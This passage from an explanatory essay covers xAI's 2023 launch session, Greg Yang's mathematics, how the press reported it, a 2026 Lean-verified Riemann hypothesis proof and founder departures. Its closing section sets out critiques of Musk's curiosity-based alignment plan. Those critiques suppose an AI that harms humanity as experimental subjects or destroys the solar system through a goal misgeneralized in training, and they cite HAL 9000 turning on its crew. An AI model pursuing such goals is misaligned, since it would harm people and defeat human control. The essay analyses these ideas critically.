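Lean cannot check whether a theorem means what its author intended, so the checkers had to examine the statement as well as the proof. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), published by the Lean and Mathlib communities the next day, certified both as correct. Two independent tools confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the version of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Experts had already vetted that version. Several checking programs, written in different programming languages, then accepted the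 proof. Two of them come with formal proofs, based on set theory, that they cannot accept a false proof. Sutherland, in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), also confirmed that the main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, so Alpöge had not added an extra assumption. Sutherland ran those checks with the help of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

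Few people had expected a proof so soon. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050. Mathematicians are also examining a 900-page draft proof that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote without AI. If it is correct, he reached the same result at about the same time.

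Judged by results, AI has met Yang's standard and probably passed it, since nobody had a confirmed proof of the Riemann hypothesis before. However, he asked for an AI good at "creating new mathematics", which also involves finding new concepts and deciding which questions to ask. Yang's own best-known achievement, Tensor Programs, is a framework that other people can use, and nobody had set it as a problem for him. Mathematicians hope the Riemann proof contains ideas of that kind, but Williams reports that it is too long and rough for anyone to tell yet. Claude's result in August is better evidence on this point, because nobody had asked for it.

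The proof also meets Musk's condition, with the example he chose. AI had arguably met it already in September, when OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid motion. That problem, like the Riemann hypothesis, carried a million-dollar prize. Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* quotes a mathematician comparing that result to the computer Deep Blue's defeat of chess champion Garry Kasparov.

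But Musk called his test "one key threshold", and passing it does not make Claude an AGI even by his definition. Szegedy's argument that mathematics would demonstrate real understanding is also open to dispute. Williams suggests that skill at proving such theorems may not extend far beyond abstract subjects like mathematics and programming, and imagines models that solve the hardest problems but struggle to plan a wedding. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, takes the proof much more seriously and called the hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

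xAI had no reported part in any of this. Yang may have had an indirect one. If he was right that frontier systems depend on hyperparameter transfer, his mathematics may have helped to train the models that produced these proofs, but there is no public evidence that Anthropic used it for Claude. His prediction about a theory of everything for neural networks has fared worse. He expected such a theory to be central to the next level of AI, and AI solved two of the most famous problems in mathematics without one.

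### The departure of the founders

Yang had left xAI by then. He stepped down in January 2026, as Bloomberg reported in *xAI Co-Founder Yang Leaves Musk’s Startup After Lyme Diagnosis* (2026). Szegedy had left in February 2025 and Wu left in February 2026, so all three founders who had spoken of an AI mathematician were gone at least nine months before Alpöge's announcement. In *X-odus*, Nolan (2026) lists three other departures up to that point. Kosic, who had warned in the Space about a monopoly on AI, had gone to OpenAI in 2024. Igor Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start a venture capital firm, and Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, left the day after Wu.

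Musk was meanwhile merging xAI into SpaceX, his rocket company, in a deal announced at the start of February 2026. It valued xAI at $250 billion and the combined company at $1.25 trillion, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s SpaceX Combines With xAI at $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (2026). In March he wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it from the foundations, a post quoted in Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026). Zhang left that week. By the end of the month Manuel Kroiss and Ross Nordeen, the last of Musk's eleven co-founders, had also left, according to The Next Web's *All 11 xAI co-founders have now reportedly left Elon Musk’s AI company* (2026).

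DoNews lists a report from May that Musk was dissolving xAI as a separate company and renaming it SpaceXAI. SpaceX had just bought Cursor, which makes AI programming tools, for $60 billion when Musk reportedly told Cursor's staff in August that xAI had "fallen behind" (Pearl, 2026, *Not ‘Used to Losing’*). In October he announced another new name, SpaceXSI, after President Trump ordered federal agencies to call AI "super intelligence" (Constantin, 2026, *Elon Musk says SpaceXAI will be renamed SpaceXSI after Trump’s AI order*). By November the unit was called the SpaceX Super Intelligence group and had just laid off about 60 people who worked on Grok's image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*.

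## How reporters and commentators described the session

Press coverage of xAI's launch said little about Yang. Of seven press reports on the Space, only the Bloomberg story by McBride and Metz, which Fortune also ran, names him. Dang and Hu of Reuters, Shin, and Hawley name nobody at the company except Musk. The Press Herald, a Maine newspaper, quotes Jimmy Ba and cites Igor Babuschkin.

One reason is that Musk did most of the talking. In Readwise's transcript, a speaker who can only be Musk tells his colleagues, "I'm talking a lot, you guys should talk more." The newsworthy remarks were also his. Dang and Hu wrote a business story about his plans to train xAI's models on public tweets and to work with Tesla, and Shin wrote about his theory that a superintelligence would find people interesting.

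### Yang in the reports of the Space

McBride and Metz gave Yang one sentence, reporting that he thought AI development had reached a point like the "invention" of quantum physics and relativity. Because this follows a sentence about Musk's new employees being bullish about AGI, the comparison reads as a claim about how fast AI was improving. Yang did think AGI was approaching, but his comparison was about the science and mathematics of neural networks.

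AI has improved so much since 2023 that Bloomberg's version now looks like a good prediction, but Yang's own version depends on a theory of neural networks that nobody has yet produced. The word "invention" is also a poor match for Yang's view, because he spoke of physicists discovering those theories and had just called mathematics the language underlying all of reality.

PYMNTS mentioned that one of xAI's eleven researchers "used to be a dubstep DJ", without naming him or saying that the break from Harvard had led him to mathematics. Its quotations also need some care. One has Musk attributing part of the energy gap between computers and brains to the difference between "a synapse and a transformer". The transcript has "transistor" (the tiny switch in a computer chip), which makes much more sense.

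DailyAI's *Musk's mission for xAI* (2023) reported that the "team", which may include Yang, hinted at a more "mathematically-driven" AI than existing products. Szegedy, Wu and Yang had all talked about mathematics in their introductions, though not all in the same sense. All three wanted an AI that does mathematics, but Yang's own research uses mathematics to understand AI. DailyAI's phrase could mean either, although its hope that such a system would help scientists with complex problems fits only an AI that does mathematics.

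DailyAI and the Press Herald both doubted that the AI of 2023 could do what Musk's team wanted. The Press Herald said there was "no evidence" that existing tools could solve unanswered scientific questions. Their doubts were reasonable at the time, but AI developed outside xAI has since come closer to the founders' hopes for mathematics than either outlet expected.

None of the seven reports mentions Tensor Programs or μP. Three of them repeated Musk's suggestion that xAI would rely less on brute-force computing than its rivals, and DailyAI complained that Musk gave little insight into the technical details, even though Yang had described one relevant technique, μP, earlier in the session.

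μP would have done little to close the gap in power use that Musk described. He compared a bank of chips that used 10 megawatts and still could not write a good novel with the part of a human brain that can, which uses roughly 10 watts, a million times less. μP saves money only on the search for settings, not on the full training run, but it was one of the few specific methods that anyone described that day.

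### The summary that circulated on Twitter

All seven reports also left out the remark about physics. It reached readers through a list of 23 points that circulated on Twitter and that a forum member copied into the thread *Elon Musk Announces xAI*. Musk and Yang are the only founders named in the list. According to the eighth point, Yang said that "the mathematics they find at xAi" could open up new perspectives on questions like the theory of everything.

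The summary fairly paraphrases about half of what Yang said. It omits his reason, which was that large networks resemble random matrices, and his warning that the idea was speculative. Its wording also suggests a company research programme with results on the way, but Yang was talking about an area of mathematics that researchers outside xAI study too.

The forum member credits the list to xAI, but a listener probably wrote it. The author calls the founders "an impressive team", refers to the company as "they", spells its name in two ways and identifies two of the questioners by their Twitter handles. A company is unlikely to write about itself that way. xAI may have reposted the list, which would explain the credit. If a listener did write it, the missing caveat is probably a note-taker's omission, and there is no reason to read it as xAI promising discoveries in physics.

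### Quotations from two days earlier

Reporters who quoted Yang directly mostly used his Twitter post of 12 July. Digital Trends, which published its article before the Space took place, quoted the post's opening, in which Yang called the mathematics of deep learning "profound, beautiful, and unreasonably effective", and his line about a "theory of everything" for large neural networks.

ETCentric's *Musk Staffs xAI with Execs from Top Technology Companies* turned Yang's general prediction about such a theory into a statement that "the startup will delve into" the mathematics of deep learning and develop the theory itself. Fortune used almost the same words in a November 2023 article about xAI's first release, so the two probably had a common source. The change is understandable, because Yang was recruiting at the time and invited mathematicians who liked the idea to contact him.

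Fortune's article also refers to "July's Twitter Spaces talk" as though there had been only one. The talk it quotes lasted an hour, and Musk's words match those in NBC San Diego's *Musk Discusses His New Company XAI, ‘Superintelligence,' and China*, which covers a separate Space he held on Wednesday 12 July with members of Congress Ro Khanna and Mike Gallagher. Fortune's article therefore seems to include nothing that Musk or Yang said in the launch Space.

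DailyAI also mixed up the two sessions. It dated the launch Space to 15 July and included Musk's comment that he would "press pause" on advanced AI if he could. NBC San Diego and NTD place that comment in the Wednesday session.

Techopedia's undated glossary entry *x.AI (xAI)* is the account furthest from Yang's words. According to the entry, Yang hinted that the company would explore the relationship between neural networks and the physicists' theory of everything. That would be a loose but defensible description of what he suggested in the Space. However, the only statement of his that the entry cites is a tweet about a different idea, a theory of everything for large neural networks.

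The entry then mentions the physicist Vitaly Vanchurin, who proposed in 2020 that the universe is fundamentally a neural network. It concludes that xAI's network "will mimic how the universe works". Yang suggested only that some of the same mathematics might turn up in both subjects.

The accounts could not agree on his profession either:

| Account | Description of Yang | Where his words or story came from |
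|---|---|---|
| McBride and Metz | Former Microsoft engineer | The Space |
| PYMNTS | Former dubstep DJ, unnamed | The Space |
| *Elon Musk Announces xAI* (the copied summary) | Co-founder | The Space |
| Digital Trends | Senior software engineer, formerly at Apple, Google and Microsoft | Post of 12 July |
| ETCentric | Former Microsoft Research executive | Post of 12 July |
| Fortune | Co-founder | Post of 12 July |
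| Techopedia | Co-founder and mathematician | A tweet, and possibly the Space |

Only Techopedia called Yang a mathematician. Digital Trends described a career that does not match the one Yang gave in the Space, where he said he went from Harvard to Microsoft Research. That career may belong to someone else with the same name.

### Musk's curiosity proposal and its critics

Commentators on AI safety were more interested in Musk's plan for making AI safe. Musk did not want to program a moral code into an AI, because someone would have to decide whose morality to use and because he thought a system built to follow a code could turn into its opposite, which he called the Waluigi problem.

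Musk also thought it dangerous to make an AI lie. He gave the example of HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which turns on its crew after receiving orders to hide the purpose of their mission. In his view, an AI that simply tried to understand the universe would have no moral code to reverse, and the truths of physics have no opposite. Such an AI would also want to keep humanity, he argued, because people are more interesting than rocks. He called the plan the best he could come up with.

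Three days after the Space, the blogger Scott Alexander published *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023) on Astral Codex Ten. He shared Musk's dislike of programming one culture's morality into an AI, but thought that a maximally curious AI would be dangerous even if it worked as intended. He noted that many scientists are curious about fruit flies and usually end up harming them. He argued that the AI might make half of humanity suffer as a control group, or learn all it wanted to know about people and move on to something else.

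Shin raised a similar worry in Fortune the same day, comparing the plan to "I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream", a 1967 short story in which a computer kills all but five people and tortures the survivors.

Alexander's other main objection was that nobody knew how to reliably give an AI this goal, or any other. Developers can reward an AI for acting curious, but many different goals produce the same behaviour during training. He imagined an AI that explores jungles and distant moons because it wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system. Once powerful enough, it might destroy the solar system so that it could be certain it knew everything about what was left.

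Alexander preferred to work on AI that follows orders. Its owner could order it to be curious and, if that went badly, order it to stop. This leaves the question of who gives the orders, which was part of Musk's worry about a single dominant company. Alexander hoped that many people would have such AIs, and that governments would keep one another in check much as they do now.

The Waluigi argument did not persuade Alexander either. OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard not to praise Hitler, and he had never seen it flip to doing so. If goals did flip, he added, a curious AI could become one that preferred dull moon rocks to interesting people. Musk's point about physics does not really answer Alexander's worry, which was about an AI's goals. Even if facts have no opposite, an AI with perfectly accurate beliefs could still have almost any goal.

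Musk does not seem to have won over his critics since. In 2026 the newsletter writer thezvi called him "more confused than ever about alignment" in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*.

Alexander does not mention Yang, partly because he relied heavily on the Wednesday session. According to NTD, his opening quotation, in which Musk talks about "banging the drum on AI safety", comes from that session. Commenters on AI safety forums also focused on curiosity, and on whether Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, should have agreed to advise xAI. None of them seems to have discussed Yang's mathematics.

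They had some reason to. Alexander argued that several goals can fit the same training. If so, developers need a way to tell which one a network has learned, and a complete theory of large neural networks might provide it. One of the unidentified speakers in the Space came close to making this point when he compared understanding an AI's inner workings to understanding a rocket, but none of the seven press reports mentioned his remark.
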